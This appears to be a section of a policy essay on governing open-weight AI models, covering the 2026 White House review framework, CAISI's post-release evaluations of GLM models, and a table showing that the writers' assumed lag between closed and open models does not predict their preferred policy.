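In 2026 the White House set up a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risks. After the Hugging Face attack, The Next Web reported that the framework did not cover open-weight models. Unlike closed models, open-weight models cannot be withdrawn after release.

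Someone who accepts the lag argument could defend this arrangement because, if closed models gain dangerous abilities first, reviewing them also gives warning of what open models will be able to do next. This was NTIA's idea of a leading indicator. But a review protects the public only if officials pass on what they learn in time, and it would miss a danger that first appeared in an open model.

The government tests open models through CAISI, but it has tested the leading ones after their release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. Defenders can use such findings to prepare, but the findings come too late for the government to prevent the release.

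Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but in July the federal government still had no detailed safety standards for American models, according to Axios. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the administration also considered sanctions against Chinese developers accused of distilling American models. Supporters of open weights worry that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on models that developers built independently.

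Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, while OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement. If open models are four months behind closed ones, an open model could match a closed model before the closed model's next test was due.

### Whether the lag changed anyone's position

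If the lag were the main crux, people who believed it was shorter should generally want tighter control. The table shows no such pattern.

| Source | Lag or gap assumed | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* | About 3 months, narrowing | Research safeguards; discuss conditions for release |
| Casper | A few months | Better safeguards and reporting |
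| Anthropic | Chinese models within a few months | Test all sufficiently capable models |
| Astral Codex Ten | About 6 months, stable | Wait |
| *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* | 6–12 months | Look urgently for alternatives to regulation |
| Centre for Future Generations | About 15% in performance | Safeguards, resilience and stricter release standards |
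| AI Frontiers | None given | Allow open models at the frontier by default |
| Nvidia | None given | Avoid premature restrictions |

The February 2026 essay assumes one of the longest lags between closed and open-weight models but gives one of the most alarmed assessments. Alexander assumes a somewhat shorter lag but is content to wait. They disagree mainly about whether governments could respond in time.

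In the table's statements, no writer attributes a change in their policy on open release to a change in the lag. Casper came closest when he told his audience that open models had moved much nearer the frontier since the previous year and that safety researchers should pay them more attention. But he changed his research priorities rather than his policy, and he still regards open models as both beneficial and dangerous.

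The Next Web reports that Anthropic's main stated worry about open weights has also shifted, from intellectual property theft to safety. Amodei says his concerns have been consistent for years and cites his early 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The February essay had criticised him for not mentioning open models in that piece. Neither The Next Web nor Amodei attributes the new emphasis to a shorter lag.

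Alexander says he changed his mind about openness, but for a different reason. In 2016, he and several others objected to OpenAI's plan to be open because they expected advanced AI to consist of algorithms that anyone could use to build a frontier laboratory. They had not foreseen how much computing power training would take. He now finds open weights less frightening because people who download a model can use it but cannot easily develop a better one.
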